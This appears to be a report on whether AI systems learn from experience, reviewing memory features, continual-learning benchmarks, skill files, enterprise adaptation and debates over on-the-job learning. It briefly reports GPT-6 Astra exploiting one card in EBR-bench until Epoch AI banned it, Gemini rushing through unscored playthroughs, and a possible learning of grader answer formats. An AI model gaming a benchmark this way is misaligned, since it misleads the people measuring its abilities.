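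Conflicts arise when a system adds a new note without finding the old one. According to a statement quoted by Thurrott, a technology news site, ChatGPT's saved memories could contradict one another. Mem0 tries to resolve conflicts when it stores a statement, but it compares the new statement only with the most similar old ones, so it may not compare "The user is a vegetarian" with "the user's favorite restaurant is a steakhouse." Even a direct correction can fail. Venkatachary describes a user who tells Gemini that they don't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

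### Written records and better note-takers

People rely on written records too. A doctor starting a night shift reads the patients' charts instead of trying to remember every case, but relying on charts doesn't mean the doctor can't learn. Hospitals use charts even though they can be incomplete, outdated or wrong.

A model using saved notes is most like a doctor reading a patient's chart when it already has the skill and lacks only the details of the case. The doctor can use the chart because of years of training that the chart doesn't contain. Pretraining gives a model much of the general knowledge that an accountant or programmer has, so notes on one company's deadlines and procedures may be all it needs for many tasks. Notes will help less if the job depends on a skill the model never acquired.

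Better models should also write better notes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it described the model writing itself a navigation guide while playing a Pokémon game. A stronger model may be more likely to record why a fix failed, date its entries and test a lesson before writing it down as a rule. The recall scores are only indirect evidence that stronger models write better notes, because a stronger model also gets more out of notes it didn't write. In Mastra's comparison, for example, the model that answered the questions changed, but a separate model wrote the notes.

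One advantage of notes over human experience is that they can be copied. A company can give a skill file to a thousand agents at once, whereas each new doctor has to train for years. A wrong rule in the file also reaches all thousand agents, but editing one line can fix it for all of them.

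## Tests of whether AI systems improve with practice

To find out whether an AI system has learned from its work, researchers have to compare it with a copy that has no experience. A high score alone isn't enough evidence, because the system may have been just as good when it started. Scores that rise over time don't prove learning either, since the later tasks may be easier.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Agents did the tasks once with a single submission per level, and once with feedback and a second attempt after a failed submission. Feedback and the second attempt raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, passed 47.7% of levels. Agents kept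 their saved notes and skills from task to task in both settings, so the increase measures the value of feedback and another attempt, not how much the earlier tasks helped with the later ones.

### Gain over a fresh start

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system in two ways. In a stateful run, it does a series of tasks in order and carries its experience along, in its context window or in notes. In a stateless run, it starts each task afresh. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the two rewards:

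$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

In one test, a system answers questions about an unfamiliar database and can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores 1 minus the share of the queries used. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases of electronics the database contains. A system that remembers where the electronics reviews are might need one query, which would score 14/15, or 0.93. If it needs three queries when it starts without that memory, it scores 12/15, or 0.80, so the gain from remembering is 0.13.

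A system that does well without experience has less room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room that was left:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}$$

Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 points on the 40 database questions when it kept its experience and 8.20 when it didn't. A perfect total is 40, so its normalized gain was

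$$\frac{22.05 - 8.20}{40 - 8.20} = \frac{13.85}{31.80} \approx 43.6\%$$

The stateless run is necessary because systems with the same final score may have learned different amounts. Two other systems, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonnet 4.6, both earned 15.0 points on the same questions with their full history in the context window. Without that history, Gemini earned 3.5 points and Sonnet 6.5. Gemini therefore learned more, with a normalized gain of 31.5% compared with Sonnet's 25.3%.

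### A database that changes halfway

Continual Learning Bench covers six domains. The tasks in each domain share a hidden structure that a system can discover by doing them but could not have learned from pretraining. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each design. The last column of the table shows Sonnet 4.6's normalized gain with full context, calculated from its reported totals.

| Domain | Length | What a system can learn | Gain |
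|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 years of furniture sales | Growth rates by product and city | 71% |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | 24% |
| Programming | 19 bug fixes in two projects | Where the code and tests are | 23% |
| Disease forecasting | 20 rounds of patient data | Which traits predict survival | 7% |
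| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | 3% |

The database contains real Amazon product data that Asawa and colleagues made harder to read. They shortened the column names, so that "price" became "prc", and stored electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. They also added decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating. A system that learns these quirks during the first few questions can answer later ones with far fewer queries.

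After question 20, the database goes through a migration, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Electronics get a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that worked on question 10 returns a plausible but outdated number on question 30. The dates of musical-instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original entries disappear. Another table gets a new name ending in "legacy" and loses some of its rows. The system has to notice these changes and look for the new data.

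### Results and the later leaderboard

Sonnet 4.6 with full context had the highest average gain, 25.4%. ACE, which keeps a playbook of advice, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. The table compares the paper's results with the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page as it stood in late November 2026.

| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain in November | Cost of a full run |
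|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems built to manage memory. Their results support this for ACE and for a notepad that the model rewrites at each step, but not for Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short statements. With the same model, Mem0 matched full context in the paper and did slightly better on the later leaderboard, at the same cost. Sonnet with full context also led Claude Code, but the difference was well within the margin of error, and the lead was gone by November.

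Gains differ widely between domains. Sales forecasting contributes almost half of the 25.4% average, and the average over the other five domains is 16%. For forecasting, the retailer's system deletes each year's sales data after a year, so an agent that saves the files has more data to fit its forecasts to. Saving files is closer to remembering facts than to acquiring a skill, but the gain metric counts both.

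The November leaderboard still lists the 12 systems from the paper, and the newest model among them is Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results for Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or anything later.

### Skill files and the choice of tasks

A test can also miss learning because its tasks have too little in common. Remembering how it fixed a website won't help an agent translate a poem. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, and compares them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The tasks cover programming, online research and reasoning about text. The ordinary sequences barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences did so more clearly. A lack of improvement on unrelated tasks is thus weak evidence that a system can't learn.

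*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics) so that later tasks draw on skills from earlier ones. After each task, the agent sees feedback and can write or revise skill files. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and field, agents scored higher on average when they worked through the sequence than when they started each task afresh. The average improvement was 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, a relative increase of 16%.

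Skill files contributed little to this. Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields with the same history and feedback but no skill files. These agents scored 0.585 on average, compared with 0.582 for agents with skill files and 0.469 for agents that started afresh. The files tended to help when a task required an exact answer or a fixed procedure, while full history alone was usually better for open-ended work. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide in *SkillLearnBench*. Every method of learning skills beat having none, but the gains came from tasks with clear, repeatable steps. Stronger models didn't reliably write better skills.

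On healthcare questions with one short correct answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 32% to 86% once it could see feedback on earlier tasks. Part of such a large gain could come from learning what form of answer the grader accepts, rather than learning more about healthcare.

*SCLATE* (2026) tested several memory systems with ten models over 30 simulated workdays. All the systems did better than no memory. But agents often have built-in memory, and adding a separate system to it lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

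### EBR-bench in July 2026

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models repeatedly play one difficult board game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorized good strategies, and it consists almost entirely of text on cards. A playthrough covers the first five days of the game's story, takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives. Agents get the rules and can take notes, which are their only way to keep specific information when the software compacts their context.

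At the launch in July, Epoch AI reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played the game 30 times in a row without improving. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than models from a year earlier, but they were already better in their first games, so comparing only the final scores could wrongly suggest that newer models learn better from practice.

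In Earthborne Rangers, the agents kept making the mistake of rushing toward objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue. A player's deck of cards also serves as their health. Each point of fatigue removes a card, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Rushing led Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to lose 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. That left them fewer than eight rounds a day, while an expert can play about 15.

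The agents also experimented very little. Players choose their own deck, and the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. Epoch AI counts 32 basic types of deck. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted toward the score, so the agents could have used the others to try different decks, but they mostly stuck to a few. Gemini hurried through playthroughs 21 to 24 to get to the ones that counted.

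Epoch AI gave the agents a strategy guide from an experienced player to test whether they could use good advice. The agents completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives with the guide, which Epoch AI considered a modest gain from something close to an answer key. A later guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, so part of the problem in July was that the agents couldn't write such instructions for themselves.

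### Human players, a banned card and an audit

Epoch AI changed the method on July 27. It now counts the better of an agent's last two playthroughs. It measures learning by comparing two kinds of run. In one, the agent plays eight practice games before the two that count. In the other, it plays only those two and has to score as high as it can immediately. The difference in score is the learning score, similar to the gain in Continual Learning Bench.

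Further experiments showed that the memory settings could affect scores as much as the original strategy guide did. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or almost three objectives, when the software compacted its context at 250,000 tokens instead of close to the limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

From mid-July to mid-August, 15 recruited people played the game through a text interface, with nearly the same information as the agents. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a bonus for completing ten or more objectives, a level Epoch AI labeled "better than AI". Two dropped out. The most objectives anyone has completed so far is all 21. Epoch AI measured the players' learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. The players knew the early games wouldn't count, which may have made their improvement look larger. The human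 and AI learning scores therefore aren't directly comparable.

GPT-6 Astra's scores rose sharply in September, largely because it had found out how to exploit one card that avoids most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had played the card but gained much less from it, and the best human player had also relied on it. Epoch AI accepts that this was legitimate play but banned the card on September 22 because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. Finding the trick may still have been real learning. The ban didn't significantly change the scores of several other leading models. According to Epoch AI, since Astra's release frontier models have done better on average than the median human player and have occasionally matched the best one.

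Generality Labs, an outside company that Epoch AI hired to audit the test, had meanwhile praised the game as a benchmark but concluded that the setup made learning harder than necessary. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganize their notes, warning them before each compaction, and giving them many more playthroughs. They also suggested switching off notes or compaction to see how much each contributed.

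Epoch AI pointed to its comparison of ten playthroughs with two as a partial answer to the last point. It had also tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost much more and made little difference. It declined to force models to reorganize their notes or to give them warnings, because it wanted to know whether they could manage their notes themselves. Epoch AI conceded that a more elaborate setup could produce more learning, so its scores are better read as measuring what models do with simple tools than the most they could do.

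At the time of the audit, the learning scores were zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two to three more. Epoch AI has also seen the more capable models write better notes. The July finding that models don't improve with practice was therefore out of date by October.

### Action efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

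Unlike EBR-bench, which gives an agent the rules, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. It tests sample efficiency directly by counting how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. If that median is 40 and a model finishes in 20, the model needed half as much experience of the level as a typical successful player.

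ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Astra also has an effort setting, which controls how much it reasons.

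| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the difference, which is 80 points at low effort, comes from what the software preserves. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, while the other harness is closer to how a customer would use Astra.

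With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but it found that frontier models now play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

Astra's notes help to explain this. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a separate setup that let it write code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked the program's predictions against what happened in the game. In EBR-bench, the July models had left contradictions in their notes.

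Comparing Astra with people by counting actions leaves out computing, and Astra's 62.7% run cost about $26,000. It also leaves out everything Astra learned in pretraining, which Chollet's definition of intelligence would count as experience. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model keeps improving over a long series of jobs, and ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

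### Stale beliefs, overreactions and bad notes

Systems that fail to learn from correction often hold on to a mistaken belief. In the database test, Asawa and colleagues frequently saw systems keep relying on an early wrong idea about the data after feedback that their answers were incorrect. The migration makes this easy to do because a wrong answer could result from either a bad query or the old column being out of date.

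Systems also make the opposite mistake of revising their conclusions too quickly. In the sales test, an agent scored 0.945, concluded that it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and predicted that they would stay at about 228 a year. Its next score was almost the same, 0.936, but it concluded that it had underestimated sales and predicted growth from 321 in the first year to 580 in the fifth. The feedback was a single score for 75 forecasts, so it provided almost no information about that bed frame. The agent gave the latest score more weight than years of sales history.

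Sometimes a system has the information it needs but doesn't use it. In the disease test, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The data for study 15 lacked the variables that defined 28 of the groups, but earlier studies had included them. The agent decided that those groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same three numbers. It scored 0.005 points, while an agent with perfect knowledge would score about 0.16 on average.

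Notes can make a system perform worse than it would with no experience. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system in sales forecasting, but in poker it won 115 big blinds (the game's standard bet), compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. The changing opponents may explain part of this. The test switches between a player who calls every bet, one who folds too often and one who bets aggressively, so a note that was right about one opponent can lead to bad play against the next.

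A similar problem arises when an agent uses one memory for different kinds of work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on a series of program repairs. An agent with a single shared memory did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. An agent that stored each lesson by task type, and retrieved it only for tasks of that type, did better than both.

Weaker models are also worse at deciding what to save. In ContinualSkillBench, GPT-4o wrote more skill files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because it tended to save a narrow lesson from each task instead of combining related ones. Better notes would not have fixed the lack of exploration in EBR-bench, because an agent that has tried only two decks can't record that a third is better. Epoch AI has since added an optional setup in which an agent can send up to four assistants to play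 separate games, partly to encourage more varied strategies.

### What the tests establish by late 2026

Most current systems do better with experience than without it, at least when the tasks have something in common. The size of the benefit varies with the model, the domain and the software around the model. The strongest recent results come from models that Continual Learning Bench hasn't tested, so its 25% figure probably understates what the best systems could do by the end of the year. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench suggest rapid progress, but both test systems on games.

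*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for a higher standard, under which a system has learned continually only if an improvement lasts, carries over to new situations and can be revised when the world changes. Continual Learning Bench directly tests whether improvements can be revised and offers some evidence on whether they carry over. Asawa and colleagues measured how much experience helped on the first task after each change of conditions, before any new feedback. For ACE and for GPT-5.4 with full context, it barely helped, so nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

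Nobody has tested whether an improvement lasts for months. The longest sequence in Continual Learning Bench is 120 poker hands, and EBR-bench now stops at ten playthroughs. Human comparisons are also scarce. Snorkel AI is still collecting human results for some of its tasks, so nobody knows how much of the available gain a person would capture on those tasks.

Nearly all the learning in these tests took place in the context window or in saved files. Asawa and colleagues left out methods that change a model's weights but want to add them. Until someone runs those methods on the same tasks, the tests can't show whether training on experience would improve a model more than saving it as text.

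## Adapting a general model to one organization

A new employee arrives with general skills and has to learn how one organization works. Some of this is documented, and the rest is tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down, such as conventions, who decides what, and which errors matter. A general model usually starts without any of this, even the documents, because few companies publish their internal records.

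### Month-end at a building-supplies wholesaler

Suppose a building supplies wholesaler closes its accounts every month. Its staff match bank statements to the ledger, investigate discrepancies between deliveries and invoices, and estimate costs that suppliers haven't billed yet (accruals). *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes software agents for such tasks, including one that calculates accruals from business rules, past patterns and cutoff dates.

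The wholesaler's trucking company sends its October bill in late November, so someone has to estimate it. The accounting manual says to record any unbilled cost above $500, but not how to estimate one. September's bill was $14,400, and a model new to the firm might reuse that figure. An experienced clerk knows that the trucking company charges $18 a pallet and that the warehouse shipped 620 pallets in October. The right estimate is 620 × $18, or $11,160, so September's figure would be $3,240 too high.

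The clerk also knows that the warehouse manager can confirm the pallet count, but only the finance director can write off missing stock. A $40 difference in petty cash can wait, but a large November sale recorded in October has to be corrected promptly because the bank checks the firm's monthly profit before renewing its loan.

### What each method can supply

Standing instructions can state the $500 threshold and the rule about write-offs. Retrieval can find the trucking contract and the October delivery log. A skill file can contain the procedure, which is to count the pallets, multiply by the contract rate, record the estimate and compare it with the bill when it arrives. If nobody has written the procedure down, a model with access to the records might work it out by dividing past estimates by past pallet counts. But no record will show that the finance director turned down two write-offs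 over the phone.

Fine-tuning is better suited to frequent, repetitive decisions. If the wholesaler gets 1,500 supplier invoices a month, two years of records contain 36,000 examples of invoices matched to accounts. The AllSpark Team used about 10,000 examples to improve a model's use of documents. Training on the wholesaler's records would also teach the model any mistakes the staff never corrected.

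In the same two years, the wholesaler has closed its books only 24 times. Reinforcement learning on whole closes would require a copy of its records from before each close, so that the model could attempt it repeatedly, and a program to score the results. Pass-or-fail scoring might teach the model very little. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine leading models on 160 accounting tasks. The best model on this measure passed only 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. If a developer used those tasks to train it with GRPO, with eight attempts per task, at least 78.5% of the groups would contain only failures and leave the weights unchanged. Partial credit would help, but someone has to write the scoring criteria, and these tasks average 13.7 each.

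| Method | Use at month-end | What the firm must prepare | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Thresholds and approval rules | A page or two of text | Test again |
| Retrieval | Contracts, delivery logs, past entries | Searchable, current records with access rights | Test again |
| Skill files | Step-by-step procedures | Short written procedures, sometimes with programs | Test again and revise |
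| Fine-tuning | Assigning invoices to accounts | Thousands of checked examples | Train again on the saved examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice at whole closes | Copies of past records and a scoring program | Train again on the saved closes |

Text takes little work to write. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that the main file of a typical public skill has only about 1,200 tokens. For fine-tuning a small model, computing may not be the main expense, since the costliest run in *Synthetic Mixed Training* would cost about $37 in processor time if the processors ran at full speed. Staff would still have to prepare the examples and check the trained model. They would have to check it again after switching to a new base model, because a LoRA add-on works only with the weights it was trained on. Reinforcement learning costs more, since the model has to attempt each long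 task many times.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that such methods don't replace learning on the job. He spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated the models 5 out of 10 at tasks like cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors became very good by noticing many small things about the audience and his tastes, without anyone building a separate training environment for each part of their work. Patel wrote this four months before Anthropic introduced skills, but a skill file helps only after someone has noticed those small things and written them down.

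### Human-written and self-written procedures

SkillsBench measures how much skill files help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, each with fixed data and a program that checks the result. The files could explain how to handle a kind of problem but not give the answer to the task. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and agent software, and human-written skill files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the nine finance and economics tasks, the rate rose from 19.1% to only 33.3%.

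The researchers also had three of the agents write their own skills before solving each task. The last column is calculated from the reported differences.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Human-written skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

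All three did worse with their own skills than with none. Sometimes the agent never opened the files it had written, or writing them took effort away from the task. Other files contained errors stated with confidence. On an earlier version of the benchmark, the loss was much smaller, at 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the versions aren't directly comparable, partly because the tasks changed.

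These agents wrote their files before they had any experience with the task. The result therefore shows that a model can't reliably write a useful procedure from general knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model could write one after several month-end closes with corrections. In ContinualSkillBench, agents wrote skills after getting feedback, but the files added little to what the agents gained from seeing the full history.

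Agents did worse with human-written skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because the file contained one complicated method and no guidance on when to use it. An instruction to always multiply the number of pallets by $18, for example, would give the wrong result in a month when the wholesaler hired a crane truck for a flat fee. Compact and standard-length files raised pass rates by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised them by only 0.7. The wholesaler would therefore probably gain little by turning its whole accounting manual into a single skill.

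An agent at a large firm would have many skills to choose from. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance dropped substantially when agents had to pick the right skills from a set that included distracting ones or search a collection of 34,000.

A skill file will work with a new model, but it may help more or less than before. With the same agent software, skills added 11.1 points for Opus 4.7 and 8.4 for Opus 4.8, which had the higher score of the two without skills. The software also matters. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% of the tasks in Google's own tool and 52.8% in another.

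### Customer-support assistants

Tacit knowledge can sometimes be extracted from records without anyone writing it down. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a GPT-based assistant that was trained on support conversations and helped customer-support workers during chats. A 2023 version of the study covered 5,179 workers, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. The assistant raised productivity, especially among newer and less skilled workers, but didn't significantly help the most skilled. An analysis of the conversations suggested that the less skilled workers had begun to communicate more like the best ones.

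The assistant could apparently learn good practice from the conversations and pass it on. Support work suits this unusually well because the transcript contains most of what the worker does. The wholesaler's ledger, by contrast, contains the clerk's final estimate but not the reasons for it.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, had less favorable results. AI improved workers' interactions with customers, but it didn't resolve more of the customers' problems, and it disrupted the work of top performers. The kind of work may explain the difference, since the earlier study concerned technical support for businesses, where conversations are longer and more complex.

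In accounting, experienced workers seem to benefit more. CFO Dive reports that Choi and Xie found less experienced accountants gain less because they may rely on AI even when it reports low confidence, or make too little use of its suggestions. Senior accountants step in when the system's confidence drops, according to Stanford's business school. Accountants here still judge which errors matter.

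### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, having worked on them for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%.

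The researchers examined 21 possible causes and considered some of them likely, including the developers' unwritten knowledge of their projects, which the AI tools lacked. A trial at Google is consistent with this explanation. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers the same assigned task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a large margin of error. The two trials also used different tools and tasks, so unwritten knowledge may not explain the difference in results.

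METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR (2026) estimates that they took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The estimates suggest that AI helped more on the original group's mature projects than on the newcomers' projects, some of which were smaller and newer. If unwritten knowledge were still the main obstacle, the opposite should be true, but the intervals overlap too much to settle the question.

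METR considers the new data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The true speedup is therefore likely larger than the estimates. If so, AI tools became more useful to these developers in less than a year without the models learning on the job.

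### The MIT NANDA report

A 2025 report from NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab, became famous for the claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail. Its lead author blamed a lack of learning. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025) gives his explanation that generic tools stall in companies because they don't adapt to how people work there. Fortune (2025) instead took the report's "learning gap" to mean that people and organizations don't know how to use the tools. Continual learning might solve the first problem, but the second calls for better training and management.

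The report doesn't clearly support the 95% figure. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who read the report several times without finding where the number came from. The report's closest finding is that 5% of organizations successfully implemented custom AI tools. Success meant a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the other 95% may still have benefited somewhat.

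It isn't clear what the 5% is a share of. The report's chart indicates that about 20% ran a pilot of such a tool. If both percentages are shares of all the companies studied, about 25% of the pilots succeeded.

Raynovich also objects that the report gives few details about how NANDA chose its 52 interviews, and that NANDA has an interest in the diagnosis because it develops technology for connecting AI agents. He admits that his own database of more than 130 corporate AI projects has the opposite bias because it focuses on successes. *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the consultancy ISG, found that 31% of the projects it studied were in full production, but that only one in four AI initiatives achieved the expected return on growth. A project can be in daily use without meeting NANDA's standard for success.

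### Accounting tests with the records supplied

The cause of a failure is hard to isolate in company surveys because one project may suffer from missing data, security restrictions, poor management and high costs all at once. A simulated company removes most of these obstacles. APEX-Accounting gives models access to the accounting system, spreadsheets and other files of each of ten fictional companies. Claude Fable 5 had the best average score but still met only 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight tries.

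Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes 59% to 79% of the top three models' failures mainly to reasoning. A model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final entry. Better access to data wouldn't fix such failures, and it isn't clear that experience would either.

AccountingBench tested models in 2025 on a year of real accounts from a software company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month but became less accurate later. A new employee would normally improve over the same year. Each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, so uncorrected mistakes carry forward. The decline could come from these mistakes, from a failure to learn, or from both.

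Comparing stateful and stateless runs, as Continual Learning Bench does, could help separate these causes. APEX-Accounting averages 16 tasks per company, which should be enough for this comparison.

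## Whether the lack of on-the-job learning limits AI's impact

In June 2025, Patel disputed the claim that AI would transform the economy even if all progress stopped. He thinks large companies make limited use of language models because it is hard to get humanlike labor out of them, not because managers are too cautious. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are valuable at work mainly because of what they learn on the job, by building up context, examining their failures and making small improvements.
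2. Current AI systems can't learn this way.
3. Prompts, summaries and extra training don't make up for it.
4. AI's economic impact will therefore stay limited until someone solves the problem.

Even a limited impact could be large. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, AI would have eliminated less than 25% of white-collar employment. He was responding to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had said that companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task, even without further progress. Nobody can test either claim, because progress didn't stop.

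### Pre-built skills and discarded experience

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, adds that the AI companies' own spending supports his view. They pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

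A third possibility is that a company expects to solve on-the-job learning in two years and can earn money from Excel skills until then. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once instead of having every copy learn them separately. But he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that he and his colleagues could easily train a model to do that. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training program for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

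*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies waste the experience their models get after release. By its figures, running models for customers takes 30 to 50% of a company's computing and does almost nothing to improve the models, even though this is where they work in real organizations and make the mistakes that matter to those organizations. "Almost nothing" is too strong for some products, since Cursor retrains its programming model on users' responses every few hours. Companies also have reasons to discard some of this experience, such as customers' privacy.

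### How much knowledge is already written down

Dario Amodei's main objection comes from programming. He told Patel in February 2026 that few people complain about Claude Code not knowing their code or not having worked at their company for a year. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code themselves. Patel answered that a codebase works as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view, because if reading the code is enough, the model has learned in its context window what a new employee takes six months to learn.

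They agree that programmers need knowledge of the project but disagree about how many other jobs record such knowledge in a form a model can read. Software is a favorable case because the code, its tests and its history are all text. The wholesaler's ledger is less favorable because it leaves out the clerk's reasons. Nobody has measured what share of paid work resembles either case. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel says that how often employees face problems nobody could train for in advance is more a question about jobs than about AI.

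The premise that AI systems can't learn on the job was too strong even in 2025. Patel described writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs. After he showed it a paragraph he had rewritten, its suggestions for the next one were good, but the model lost this improvement when the session ended. Since then, memory features have begun to carry notes between sessions, and some models released in 2026 have improved with practice at a board game. A more accurate premise would be that AI systems learn less from experience than people do, and that nobody has shown them improving over months of work.

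Patel's own tasks show some of the change. His rating of models at choosing podcast clips rose from 5 out of 10 in June 2025 to about 7 in February 2026, though he still hired people to do it. By September, his episode page carried an advertisement in which he says his team uses an assistant called Grok Bot, which suggests edits using a file of his preferences and sends him possible clips, so his editors don't have to go through hours of footage. A paid advertisement is weak evidence, and he still has editors. But a file of preferences is close to the written instructions he had said could never teach a model the job.

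### Training costs and the number of uses

Very inefficient training can still make sense for AI companies because they train a model once and use it billions of times. Patel grants this point and illustrates it with a hypothetical person who could become a competent programmer only by reading all the public code on GitHub. Nobody would train that person, who would be old before starting work and could then handle only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in parallel and then work on any number of projects at once.

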